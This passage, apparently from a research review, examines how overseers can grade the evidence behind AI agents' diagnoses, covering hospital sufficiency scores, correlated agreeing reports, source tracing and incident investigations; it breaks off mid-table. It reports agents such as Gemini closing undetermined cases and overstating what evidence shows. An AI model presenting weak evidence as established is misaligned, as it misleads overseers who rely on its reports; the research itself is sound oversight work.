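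Each hospital would therefore set its own cut-off at the top-scoring half of its past cases. If the Wilson lower bound for that half is at least 95%, the hospital accepts new diagnoses above the cut-off after one run. Otherwise, it tests repeat-run consistency over five runs in the same way. If that fails too, every case goes to a clinician. The rating adds less than 0.3% to consultation time.

### Common emergencies

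The first test used 551 emergency cases covering seven common conditions. The doctor model was right in 84.03% of them. In the half with the highest sufficiency scores, it was right in 98.91%, with three errors in 276 cases. Ranking the cases by consistency across five runs gave the same 98.91% but took about five times the computing. Ranking them by token probability, the average probability the model gave to the words of its diagnosis, did much worse, at 89.82%, or 28 errors.

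The researchers also had the reader write a probability between 0 and 1 from the same evidence, with the diagnosis still hidden. More than 60% of cases got either 1.0 or 0.95, so no cut-off could pick out the top half. If a hospital wanted 98% of the accepted diagnoses to be right, the written probabilities would let it accept between 39.56% and 60.44% of cases, depending on how it broke ties. The sufficiency score was different for every case and would let the hospital accept 59.53%.

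When ties were broken in its favor, the written number did as well as the sufficiency score. Some of the score's advantage must therefore come from its finer scale rather than from a better judgment of the evidence.

The choice between grading evidence and relying on confidence depends more on how the evidence score compares with the model's confidence in the diagnosis itself. Qiu and colleagues measured that confidence by showing the model the submitted diagnosis along with the evidence and asking for a number from 0 to 1. They conclude that self-reported confidence misses errors and that hiding the reasoning makes the rating more reliable. But in a set of 30 paired comparisons between signals, no difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (every adjusted *P* value was at least 0.110). The study therefore doesn't establish that hiding the diagnosis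 helps, though it may.

Another team got similar results with the diagnosis in view. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* covers 546 emergency admissions, 437 of them from the benchmark that supplied the 551 cases. After one investigation, its agent's confidence in its own diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.831. Consistency across five runs had AUROCs of 0.827 to 0.870 for three versions of another agent, and the differences were not statistically significant. The first agent was right in 265 of the 269 cases (98.5%) where its confidence was highest.

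The two studies used different doctor models and partly different cases, so they can't show which method is better. Both took probabilities directly from a model instead of asking it to write a number, which may matter more than whether the rater sees the diagnosis.

### Harder cases

Qiu and colleagues then tested the method on groups of patients in which it was more likely to fail. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of all wrong diagnoses that fell in the top-scoring half. This share would be about 50% if the score were useless.

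| Patients | Cases | Right, all cases | Right, top half | Share of errors in top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven common emergencies | 551 | 84.03% | 98.91% | 3% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 599 | 81.47% | 96.67% | 9% |
| Mixed specialties | 274 | 48.18% | 55.47% | 43% |
| Mixed specialties, larger doctor model | 274 | 66.79% | 81.02% | 29% |
| Mixed specialties, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as doctor | 274 | 73.36% | 86.13% | 26% |
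| Liver cancer, complete record | 181 | 92.27% | 98.90% | 7% |
| Liver cancer, radiologists' conclusions removed | 181 | 86.19% | 94.51% | 20% |
| Liver cancer, no imaging | 181 | 79.01% | 84.62% | 37% |
| Liver cancer, more patients with the rarer type | 514 | 80.35% | 88.33% | 30% |

The patients with abdominal pain had appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder, diverticulitis or pancreatitis. The top half contained ten errors in 300 cases, compared with three when cases were ranked by consistency across five runs. In one of the ten cases, the ultrasound showed gallstones and a little fluid around the gallbladder, but no thickened wall and no tenderness when the probe pressed on it. The doctor model diagnosed biliary colic, which is pain from gallstones without inflammation. The recorded diagnosis was an inflamed gallbladder, which the model correctly diagnosed in the other four runs from the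 same ultrasound findings.

The run with the wrong diagnosis received a sufficiency score of 0.853, high enough for automatic acceptance. Qiu and colleagues say the evidence was sufficient but the doctor model misread it. A rater who never sees the diagnosis can't catch a misreading. But the ultrasound findings were mixed, so a stricter rater might reasonably have called them insufficient.

Some of the score's success with abdominal pain may come from recognizing appendicitis, which is easier to diagnose. The doctor model was right in 95.82% of the 239 appendicitis cases and about 72% of the others. If a hospital accepted half the cases, taking every appendicitis case and choosing the rest at random, about 91% of the accepted diagnoses would be right. That would account for more than half of the improvement from 81.47% to 96.67%. Confidence can benefit in the same way. In *Auditable Clinical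 Support with Decision Agents*, 130 of the 269 accepted cases were appendicitis, and the agent got all 130 right.

On cases from nine groups of specialties, the doctor model was too weak for the task. One patient had tuberculosis of the central nervous system. Three of the five runs found tuberculosis DNA in the spinal fluid, which is about as sufficient as evidence can be. The doctor model still reached three different wrong diagnoses in those runs, including Lyme disease of the nervous system and a brain infection caused by tapeworms. The other two runs never ordered the test and diagnosed a stroke.

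Replacing the doctor model helped much more than replacing the reader. With the same small reader, a larger doctor model raised accuracy in the top half from 55.47% to 81.02%, and the cloud-hosted DeepSeek V4.1 Flash raised it to 86.13%. On the common emergencies, two other readers, one of them much larger, ranked the cases no better than the small one. The larger reader also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale.

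Of the 181 liver patients in the main group, 156 had hepatocellular carcinoma and 25 had the rarer intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma, which starts in the bile ducts inside the liver. The doctor model read each patient's record in one step, without asking questions or ordering tests. With the complete record, 98.90% of the diagnoses in the accepted half were correct, but every patient in that half had hepatocellular carcinoma. Across the whole group, the doctor model was only as accurate as a simple search for cancer terms in the imaging reports.

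The researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions, leaving their descriptions of the scans, and then removed the imaging reports altogether. Accuracy in the half of diagnoses with the best-rated evidence fell to 94.51% and then to 84.62%. Without the imaging reports, these diagnoses were no more accurate than answering "hepatocellular carcinoma" for every patient, which would have been right 86.19% of the time. Repeating the analysis didn't help with many of these errors, because the doctor model reached the same wrong diagnosis from the same incomplete record.

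The score did respond to missing imaging when most other patients had imaging reports. In the group of 514, 11 patients had no imaging reports, and none scored in the top half. If missing imaging had not affected the score, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 2,000. But a cut-off that accepts the top half of a group does so even if every record lacks imaging.

A cut-off fixed in advance avoids that problem, and the other team applied one to its confidence score. With complete records, the agent accepted 49.7% of cases. With the patient's history withheld, it accepted 35.1%, and 97.5% of those were right. When the researchers replaced the decisive test results with normal ones, it accepted 4.2%, and 84.3% of those were right. Confidence can therefore fall when evidence is missing, although it did not in *TriFleetRCA*.

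### More evidence and decisive evidence

A sufficiency rating might rise with the amount of evidence even when the decisive finding is missing. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) tested this by showing models different parts of the same case. Each model chose between answering now and seeking more information, and the probability it gave to answering now served as its sufficiency rating. The researchers compared this rating with how often the model answered correctly in ten attempts.

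One case involved a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray can show a blockage, but only a biopsy confirms the disease. The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's ratings before and after training on cases with known success rates.

| Evidence shown | Correct answers | Rating before training | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
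| History and X-ray | 40% | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The same thing happened with general-knowledge questions that needed three linked facts. When the agent had only the first two facts, its evidence rating averaged 0.71 before training, although only 6% of its answers were correct. Training lowered the average rating to 0.16.

The sufficiency score that Qiu and colleagues used may share this weakness, since it comes from an untrained model of the same family. Their correction removes a fixed preference for certain levels, but it does not remove a tendency to give higher scores to longer records.

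On emergency abdominal cases, the untrained evidence rating from Qwen3.5-4B, the doctor model in the hospital tests, had an AUROC of 0.761, almost the same as the 0.763 for the model's written estimate of its chance of answering correctly. Training raised the rating's AUROC to 0.830. But a trained rating predicts how often a particular model will be right, rather than judging only the evidence, so the same file can be sufficient for a strong model and insufficient for a weak one. The trained rating is useful for deciding whether to accept a diagnosis, but it is closer to calibrated confidence than to a GRADE rating.

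The benefits of training only partly carry over to new kinds of case. After training on exam cases, Qwen3.5-9B ranked the hospital cases better (its AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.746), but its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167.

### A sufficiency score and an evidence grade

The emergency results are good evidence that a model can find many wrong diagnoses without seeing them. But a sufficiency score only rates whether the record is enough for some diagnosis, while an evidence grade rates how well the record supports the agent's diagnosis. In the tuberculosis case, the evidence was strong but didn't support the conclusions. A grader who saw both could have rated the evidence for each wrong diagnosis very low.

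*DIPSY* (2026), a test of AI systems that conduct psychiatric interviews, checks the evidence for a diagnosis by measuring how many of the official criteria for that disorder the interview established. The score is a weighted average in which required symptoms count twice as much as optional ones, and it also includes other requirements for the diagnosis. It can be high for a wrong diagnosis if the patient happens to meet the criteria, or low for a correct one if the interviewer never asked about them. An outside grader would do something close to this, but outages and accidents rarely have an agreed list of criteria.

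The sufficiency score also comes without reasons, so a clinician who sees a score of 0.4 can't tell from it whether to order a scan or repeat a blood test. Qiu and colleagues did not test separate ratings for bias, indirectness, inconsistency or imprecision, so we can't tell from their results whether any of GRADE's domains would help.

The four confident errors in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* suggest how reasons might help. In each, the agent's confidence jumped after a single imaging report. One patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the ultrasound report called the findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), and the agent adopted that diagnosis without ever ordering the enzyme tests for pancreatitis. When the researchers added the recorded result of one of these tests, the agent kept its diagnosis, but its confidence fell to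 0.62, below the cut-off of 0.70. In the other three cases, the agent gave the correct diagnosis once they removed the report.

A grader with a list of questions could have noticed that the diagnosis was based on one report and that an obvious test was missing. Nobody has checked how often such a grader would also object to correct diagnoses, many of which are based on one good scan.

In the main experiments, Qwen3.5-4B also played the simulated patient and judged whether each diagnosis was right. Its verdicts seem reliable for the emergency cases, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agreed with 99.46% of them. For the mixed specialties, agreement was between 86% and 90%, so those accuracy figures are less certain. A model used as both doctor and reader could miss the same things in both roles, though the other readers did no better. None of the readers was among today's strongest models, which may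 judge evidence differently.

The study was also retrospective. The doctor model could get results only for tests that real clinicians had ordered, so the records already reflected much human judgment about what to look for. Clinicians did not use the scores to make decisions. Qiu and colleagues suggest hiding the agent's diagnosis from clinicians who review the deferred cases, in case a wrong one sways them, but they did not test this.

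Much of the protection in their system comes from measured accuracy rather than the sufficiency score. The researchers simulated the whole procedure 200 times for each group, randomly splitting the cases into past and new ones. The single run qualified in 98% of simulations for common emergencies but only 17.5% for abdominal pain, where five runs qualified in nearly all the rest. For mixed specialties, nothing qualified, even after the researchers lowered the target to 90%. Relying on the sufficiency score alone would have passed half of the mixed-specialty cases, with an accuracy of 55.47%.

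The check on past cases can also be too strict when there are few of them. The complete liver records qualified in only 28% of simulations, although 98.90% of the accepted diagnoses were right. Each simulation had only 60 past cases above the cut-off, so a single error was enough to fail the check. An overseer with even fewer past cases would have to rely on the sufficiency score without the check that detected the score's failures in the hospital.

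## Whether agreeing agents and sources count as independent evidence

In the hospital tests, agreement across five runs was a useful sign that a diagnosis was right, but some patients got the same wrong diagnosis from the same incomplete record in run after run. Models from three companies also agreed on many wrong predictions about software repairs. When several agents or sources agree, an overseer therefore needs to know whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Epidemiologists face the same problem when several studies agree.

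### Triangulation

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define triangulation as combining results from several methods whose main sources of bias are unrelated. Such methods are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer. They say researchers should state each method's main bias and which way it probably shifts the result, and ideally include methods with opposite biases. The methods must also address the same causal question, and researchers must allow for differences in how long people were exposed to the suspected cause.

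Studies using three different methods agree that lower blood pressure prevents heart disease. One group of studies followed about 958,000 adults for an average of 13 years. A second group was 25 randomized trials of blood-pressure drugs, which lasted 4.6 years on average. The third compared people with and without inherited gene variants that lower blood pressure. Lifestyle has little influence on who inherits these variants, so the comparison resembles a trial that lasts a lifetime.

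The estimated benefit was largest in the genetic study and smallest in the trials. Bias would probably have produced a different order, because the main known biases exaggerate the benefit in the trials and the follow-up studies, while the genetic estimate seems to have little bias. Length of exposure explains the order much better, since people in the genetic study had lived with lower blood pressure for about 55 years.

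Disagreement between methods exposed a bias in research on breastfeeding and body weight. Studies of mostly European families found that breastfed children later had a lower body mass index (BMI). But in Britain, richer and better-educated mothers breastfeed more, so family circumstances could explain the difference. In five low- and middle-income countries, where that pattern was absent or reversed, researchers found no link between breastfeeding and BMI. A trial with 17,046 women in Belarus greatly increased breastfeeding but had no effect on the children's BMI at six or eleven.

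Lawlor and colleagues added a check using British data. Breastfed children were less likely to be obese, but their parents also reported fewer pigeons and more mice getting into the home. Breastfeeding is very unlikely to affect pigeons or mice, so family circumstances probably explain all three links.

Repeating a study is not triangulation, because every repeat can have the same bias. Results from several statistical methods applied to one dataset also share its measurement errors and missing variables.

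Even very different study designs can share a bias. Statins and some gene variants lower cholesterol by acting on the same enzyme. If statins also affect heart disease in some other way, the variants probably do too. A statin trial and a study of those variants could then give the same wrong estimate of cholesterol's effect.

In GRADE, inconsistent results across studies can lower the evidence rating, but consistent results can't raise it. In triangulation, agreement does strengthen a conclusion when the methods have unrelated biases, and researchers use disagreement to work out which method is biased.

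Running one agent five times on the same logs is like applying five statistical methods to one dataset, because any error in the data can affect every result. To triangulate, an agent needs observations with different possible sources of error.

At the ticket-booking site, the memory graphs from the day of the concert sale could exaggerate a leak, because heavy traffic also raises memory use. A test of the new release on a quiet spare server would tend to understate a leak that grows with each request. If memory rose steadily in both places, neither bias could explain the agreement.

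*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary methods in advance instead of combining whatever results already exist. An agent could do this by listing how its first observation might mislead it, then looking for another that would not mislead it in the same way. Asking another agent for its opinion is a poor substitute. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model is more likely to adopt another system's mistake if it already found that wrong answer plausible, and a second copy of the same model will often find the same wrong answers plausible.

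### Many reports from one root

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, works out mathematically when another report adds evidence. (In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many.) An evidence root is an original observation that one or more reports derive from. Suppose three analysts predict that a company will default on its debts. Their reports have three roots if one analyst read the company's accounts, another studied its bank payments and the third interviewed its suppliers, but only one root if all three relied on the same credit report.

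Bara's first result is that reports produced only from one root can't together hold more information about the truth than the root does. If Θ is the truth, E is the root and Y is the whole set of reports, then:

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The result follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem. A second report can still be useful, because the first may have missed or misread part of the root. A model may also add relevant knowledge from its training, which is another source of evidence.

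The second result is that someone who sees only the reports can't tell whether they share a root. Suppose a new release is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and two reports, each with a 70% chance of being right, say it is faulty. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of a fault is 70%. If the two are independent, it is 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84.5%. Someone with only the reports has to give the same answer in both cases, so that answer will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

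Bara tested the consequences with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. A memo gave one division's revenue directly, another's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth since the previous quarter, so the model had to calculate the total. The memos were also somewhat wrong about the true revenue.

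Bara combined the model's estimates as if they were independent and calculated a 95% interval, which should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The interval contained the true revenue for 94.0% of 300 companies with one report per company, but for only 26.3% with 32 reports on the same memo. The interval from 32 reports was much narrower, but averaging the estimates reduced the variance of their error by only 18%.

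Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and increased the number of separate memos behind them. The method that treated the reports as independent had 40.0% coverage when all 16 came from one memo and 92.7% when each had its own. A method that allowed for shared memos had the same coverage when each report had its own memo. The experiment used one small model and artificial documents, so these percentages won't carry over to outages, but any method that treats dependent reports as independent will be overconfident.

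Similar wording is a poor guide to whether reports share an original source. When Bara reworded reports without changing their estimates, a program that groups similar reports found 1.4 more groups on average. When Bara quadrupled the number of original sources, the program found only 0.04 more groups. The rewording was deliberately artificial, so ordinary reports may be easier to sort by source.

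Some models treat copies of a report as further confirmation of its claims. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of false claims about invented people after one news report and 71% after three identical copies. Gemini Pro accepted 76% after three identical copies and 100% after three differently worded reports, though nothing showed that the outlets had reported independently.

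### How much extra reports are worth

If *m* reports share some of their errors, the number of independent reports they are worth is:

effective number = *m* ÷ (1 + *r*(*m* − 1))

The number *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. If *r* is 0, every report counts in full, and if it is 1, all the reports together count as one. For values in between, the effective number of independent reports never exceeds 1 ÷ *r*, however many reports there are.

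In Bara's experiment, the model's errors in reading the same memo had a correlation of 0.719. Five readings therefore count as 5 ÷ (1 + 0.719 × 4), or about 1.3 independent readings, and 32 count as about 1.4. These figures cover only reading errors. All the reports on a memo also share the memo's own error, and including it raises the correlation to about 0.81, based on Bara's estimates of both kinds of error. As evidence about the true revenue, both five reports and 32 count as only about 1.2 independent reports.

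Using different models makes agents' judgments more independent, but only partly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391.

| Number of reports | One model, reading errors only (*r* = 0.719) | One model, all errors (*r* = 0.81) | Different models (*r* = 0.391) |
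|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 1.37 | 1.22 | 2.44 |
| No limit | 1.39 | 1.23 | 2.56 |

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. The majority vote was also hardly more accurate than the best single model (72.0% versus 71.8%). These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may share more or fewer errors.

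The formula requires every report to have the same error variance, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, and every pair of reports to have the same correlation. It measures information exactly only if the errors also follow a normal distribution, and Bara's data had more extreme errors than a normal distribution would produce. The correlations between pairs of Kohli's models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a method that allows unequal correlations gave nearly the same effective number. A constant bias shared by all the reports does not affect the correlation.

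The formula is only approximate for diagnoses, which are usually right or wrong rather than numerical. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for three agreeing yes-or-no reports from one source, each with a 65% chance of being right. With a correlation of 0.3, the three are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88.

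Estimating *r*, like calibration, requires past cases with known answers. The formula is probably most useful as a warning. If the correlation is 0.5, agreeing agents can't provide more evidence than two independent ones, no matter how many there are.

The simpler rule of counting each source once discards evidence when reports from the same source are only partly dependent. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in nearly every case. Telling these two models to count each source once made their answers worse when the reports were independent. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three fully dependent reports as worth 2.9 independent ones, so the instruction helped it in those cases.

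The researchers later replaced the exact figures on dependence with a verbal description. Opus had given almost exactly the right answer in all 998 cases with the figures, but did so in 319 of them with the description. The best models can evidently do the calculation, so the harder task is finding out how the reports are related.

### Tracing reports to their sources

The reports don't show where their evidence originated, so someone has to record the origin of each one. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), honest agents sometimes kept relaying false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left the group. The paper recommends keeping first-hand evidence separate from relayed evidence. *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes grouping sources by origin and applying the discount formula within each group, so that a source that shares its origin with no other still counts in full. The paper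 does not test this grouping rule.

Recording where evidence came from doesn't help if the agent ignores the record. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested separately whether models could recognize that a medical report came from a trial they had already seen and how they combined the evidence. Models that recognized the shared trial could still count the new report as independent confirmation.

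*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) borrows a much older system, used to trace hadith, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, passed on through chains of narrators. Scholars attached the full chain to each report, graded every narrator's integrity and precision, and gave the chain the grade of its weakest narrator. A gap in the chain lowered its grade, and independent chains could raise it. Scholars judged the content separately, because a reliable chain can still carry a mistake.

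In Raja's version, the narrators include original sources, programs that extract text, and AI models. Two chains count as independent only if they share no narrator, model family or original source. Hadith scholars had a similar worry about chains that looked separate but all passed through one person. The system is less strict than a weakest-link rule alone because independent chains can raise a grade.

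Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. Four simulated programs corrupted claims at rates of 1%, 2%, 15% and 18%, and each claim passed through two of them. The system learned suitable grades for three programs but never graded the worst one. Raja attributes this to that program handling too few of the claims used for grading. This is puzzling, because the setup divided claims at random between it and one other program.

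The system approved no corrupted claims, but in the main comparison it approved only 4.8% of all claims, because its content checker couldn't evaluate most ordinary prose. Raja therefore couldn't compare the system's error rate with that of a simpler method that approved the same share of claims.

In a separate test, Raja looked for matching statements in two physics textbooks with different authors and publishers. The system raised the grade for all 104 matches. This result confirms that the software follows its rule, but Raja did not test whether claims with raised grades are more often true. Two textbooks can also repeat the same mistake without sharing any recorded narrator.

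Bara makes the same point about evidence roots. Two separate sensors can still pick up the same environmental noise, and people or agents who benefit from seeming independent may hide a shared source. Within a single investigation, an overseer can at least check the agent's tool log to see which query or document each finding came from.

### Counting independent lines in an agent's report

An overseer can use these ideas without estimating any correlations. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole.

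1. Write down the claim and list everything the agent cites for it, including agreement from other agents.
2. Trace each item to an original observation, and set aside any item that has no traceable origin.
3. Group the items that come from the same observation.
4. Merge groups that a single mistake could have affected, such as readings from two servers with the same faulty clock.
5. Drop any group that would probably look the same if the claim were false.
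6. Count the groups that remain, and note the direction in which each is most likely to mislead.

Suppose 40 of 100 wedding guests fall ill. An agent reports with 95% confidence that the chicken was to blame, and cites seven items.

| What the agent cites | Where it comes from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Health department notice naming the chicken | One guest's phone call | Nothing, because the guest was guessing |
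| Newspaper article | The notice | Nothing |
| Post on a catering website | The newspaper article | Nothing |
| Questionnaire in which 36 of 60 guests who ate chicken were ill, and 4 of 40 who didn't | The guests' answers | One line of evidence |
| Agreement from a second agent | The same questionnaire | A check on the first agent's reading |
| Laboratory report of salmonella in leftover chicken | Food from the kitchen | One line of evidence |
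| Agreement from a third agent | The questionnaire and the laboratory report | A check on the first agent's reading |

The seven items provide two independent lines of evidence. The guest who phoned would probably have blamed some dish whatever the cause, so step 5 excludes the call and the two stories based on it. The other two agents might catch a misread number, but they add no new observations of the food or the guests.

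The questionnaire may exaggerate the link, because guests who had read the notice and fallen ill may have been more likely to remember eating chicken. The laboratory test is biased the other way if the kitchen cooked the leftover pieces longest, since that would have killed more of the bacteria. The test still found salmonella, which rumors among the guests can't explain.

"Moderate" seems a fair rating on the scale proposed earlier for diagnoses. It means relying on the claim but making one more independent check, and the obvious one is to test the other leftovers. A contaminated dessert could have spread salmonella to the chicken in the refrigerator and would also explain why four guests fell ill without eating any chicken.

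## Evidence the agent never collected and conclusions that overstate it

A rater who traces every item in an agent's report to its source can still get the grade wrong, because the agent chose which sources to look at. At the ticket-booking site, the agent accurately recorded three findings that fitted a memory leak but never looked at traffic, the check most likely to prove that diagnosis wrong.

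Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a leak and a surge in traffic are equally likely causes of the crashes, and each of the agent's three findings has a 90% chance of turning up if there is a leak and an 80% chance if there is a surge. If the findings are independent, all three raise the probability of a leak only from 50% to 59%. Suppose also that a traffic query has an 80% chance of showing normal traffic if there is a leak but only a 5% chance if there is a surge. That result alone would raise the probability of a leak from 50% to 94%, yet a rater who counts supporting findings would rate it below the other three.

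GRADE raters have a similar problem when disappointing trials go unpublished. Comparing records doesn't solve the problem, because it won't reveal a gap they all share, such as the imaging that all the liver patients lacked.

### Right diagnoses with gaps in the evidence

*Cloud-OpsBench* requires evidence of three facts on average for each cloud fault, and it usually accepts several ways to establish each fact. An agent's evidence is complete if its queries returned enough to establish the required facts.

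In one case, an agent correctly reported that a login service was using the wrong port for its database. The service's settings pointed to port 34001, and the agent confirmed that nothing answered there. But it never looked up the database's correct port, 3306. The connection could also have failed because the database had stopped running. In another case, an agent saw response times jump from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and correctly concluded that a delay in the program's code was responsible. It never opened the code, which contained a three-second pause.

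Both diagnoses are right, but they deserve a low grade because the evidence also fitted other causes. The missing facts matter for the repair too, since an engineer needs the right port number or the faulty line of code.

This table compares how often diagnoses with and without complete evidence are right. The percentages are calculated from the benchmark's published rates for three models on two test systems, an online shop and a train-ticket service.

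| Model and system | Right when evidence was complete | Right when evidence was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, online shop | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-5, train tickets | 96% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, online shop | 88% | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B, online shop | 61% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, train tickets | 54% | 6% |

These large differences support the idea that well-supported diagnoses are right more often. But they probably overstate what a rater could achieve during an outage. The benchmark's designers knew the cause when they wrote each list of facts, so an agent with complete evidence had already looked in the right place. Easy faults also tend to produce both complete evidence and right answers.

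The researchers manually checked 100 correct diagnoses that had incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent had stopped at a log message or event that showed the symptom, without tracing it to its source. In 22, the evidence also fitted other faults. In the remaining 5, the agent had established the cause in a valid way that was not on the list. Some of the 73 may deserve better than a low grade, because an error message that names the fault can be strong evidence.

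The program that runs a model can affect how complete the model's evidence is, even when accuracy stays the same. The researchers ran GLM-5.1 inside several agent programs. On the online shop, two of these programs were each right in 84% of cases, but one had complete evidence in 68% of cases and the other in 81%.

### Missed checks, misread signals and bad queries

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 investigations by nine agent programs into simulated software faults. They looked most closely at ThinkDepth.ai, a general research agent, which they ran on 500 faults with each of two models. It blamed the wrong service 50 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 times with Qwen3.5-Plus. Two of the researchers reviewed all 154 failures and recorded the problems in each. The table shows how common some of these problems were, and a single failure could have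 several.

| Problem | Sonnet's failures | Qwen's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |
| Claimed that a fault spread between two services without checking the calls between them | 54% | 68% |
| Did not check the resources or restarts of a specific component | 34% | 63% |
| Took missing or flat data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
| Trusted the most conspicuous symptom too much | 42% | 33% |
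| Misread what a signal meant, such as which side of a call had failed | 86% | 62% |
| Kept an early theory despite contrary evidence | 28% | 35% |
| Gave up on a data source after an error or empty result | 0% | 12% |

Sonnet's failures involved fewer missed checks but more misread signals. If other strong models follow this pattern, raters who look only for missing checks will catch fewer of the failures as agents improve, and they will have to read the results themselves.

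Raters also have to read the agent's queries. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, some agents tested a connection on the wrong port and treated the resulting failure as a symptom of the outage. The log recorded the failure accurately, but the agents had caused it. Other agents ignored empty results that were clues, such as one showing that a service had no running copies.

Collecting more evidence does not necessarily lead to a better diagnosis. Lu and colleagues found that wrong diagnoses took more rounds of queries than right ones, by up to 11 on average. Riddell and colleagues tested their older open models with one type of data removed at a time. Removing records of calls between services often improved the diagnoses, because the models had focused on those calls and ignored other links, such as which machine a service ran on.

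Lu and colleagues provide more evidence that flaws in an investigation predict errors. They looked for eleven kinds of flaw in 684 investigations of a separate set of incidents, and found an average of 3.3 kinds when the diagnosis was wrong and 0.7 when it was right. This is encouraging for outside grading, but the researchers identified the flaws by comparing each investigation with the evidence expected for the known fault. A rater who didn't know the fault would miss some flaws and might object to harmless shortcuts.

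### Cases that should stay open

Most tests of diagnostic agents assume that every case has an answer. Official investigators often conclude that the cause is undetermined, and an agent with the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) introduces Nautil, a set of 731 investigation files, to test whether agents do.

| Source | Files | Cause determined | Cause undetermined |
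|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and chemical-safety boards | 140 | 110 | 30 |
| US aviation accident reports | 142 | 19 | 123 |
| US vehicle-defect investigations | 130 | 7 | 123 |
| Server incidents at an internet company | 319 | 259 | 60 |

The agent starts with a short brief, a few items of evidence and an index of neutral titles for the rest. A typical file has 115 items. The agent can request up to 12 at a time and has at most 15 turns. It then either closes the case with a conclusion that cites the evidence, or leaves it open and states what is missing.

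The server incidents had no official reports, so OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol decided which ones had enough evidence to close. When it later investigated the test incidents under the same conditions as the other models, it closed only 5 of the 39 it had originally marked as closed. Bi and colleagues therefore based their main results on the 64 test cases with official reports, 23 with a determined cause and 41 without. Their findings on accidents and vehicle defects are much firmer than those on server outages.

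The frontier model tested, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified the right cause in 84% of the 64 cases. It closed all 23 cases that had a determined cause, but also 17 of the 41 that did not. GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, found that 91% of Gemini's answers overstated the evidence by presenting as established what it only suggested. These included the answers in all 17 cases that Gemini closed even though they had no determined cause.

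In one of the undetermined cases, a small plane failed to climb after takeoff and hit trees. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. A test after the accident found one weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. Gemini attributed the crash to reduced engine power, wrote that the reason for the weak cylinder could not be determined, and closed the case anyway. This was a fairly mild error, since Gemini's account was close to the official one. An untrained small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made a worse error by treating the unsupervised test as proof of engine failure.

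The 91% figure also depends heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 found overstatement in 55% of the same answers. On a separate sample of 50 answers from other models, GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet 5 agreed about overstatement only half the time (kappa 0.15). Overstatement was common by either count, but an outside grader would have to make the same judgment that these two strong models often disagreed about.

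Bi and colleagues conclude that knowing when to close a case does not come with general capability. Their figures for GPT-6 Sol suggest that frontier models differ in this ability. GPT-6 Sol left 85% of the undetermined cases open and closed 78% of the others, and Sonnet 5 found overstatement in only 5% of its answers. GPT-6 Sol had an advantage because it had helped prepare the data, and the judge's reference material included its earlier answers. Even so, restraint may be less rare among strong models than the result for Gemini suggests.

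### Testing whether a conclusion depends on the evidence

An agent could do well on these cases without reading them, because safety boards usually determine a cause and the aviation and vehicle files usually end without one. A rule that uses only the source of the file, closing every board case and leaving every other case open, gets 18 of the 23 determined cases right (78.3%) and 36 of the 41 undetermined ones (87.8%). Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 83.0%, higher than Gemini's 79.3%.

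Bi and colleagues therefore also measured balanced accuracy within each source, where this rule always scores 50%. Gemini scored 77.0%, so it was using more than the source. But that figure is imprecise because only five of the aviation and vehicle test cases had a determined cause.

In their other test, they took each of the 23 determined cases and deleted every item that GPT-6 Sol had cited in its original answer. They also made a control version of each case by deleting the same number of other items instead. An agent that relies on the evidence should usually close the control version and leave open the version without the cited items.

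| Model | Closed the control version | Closed without the grounds |
|---|---|---|
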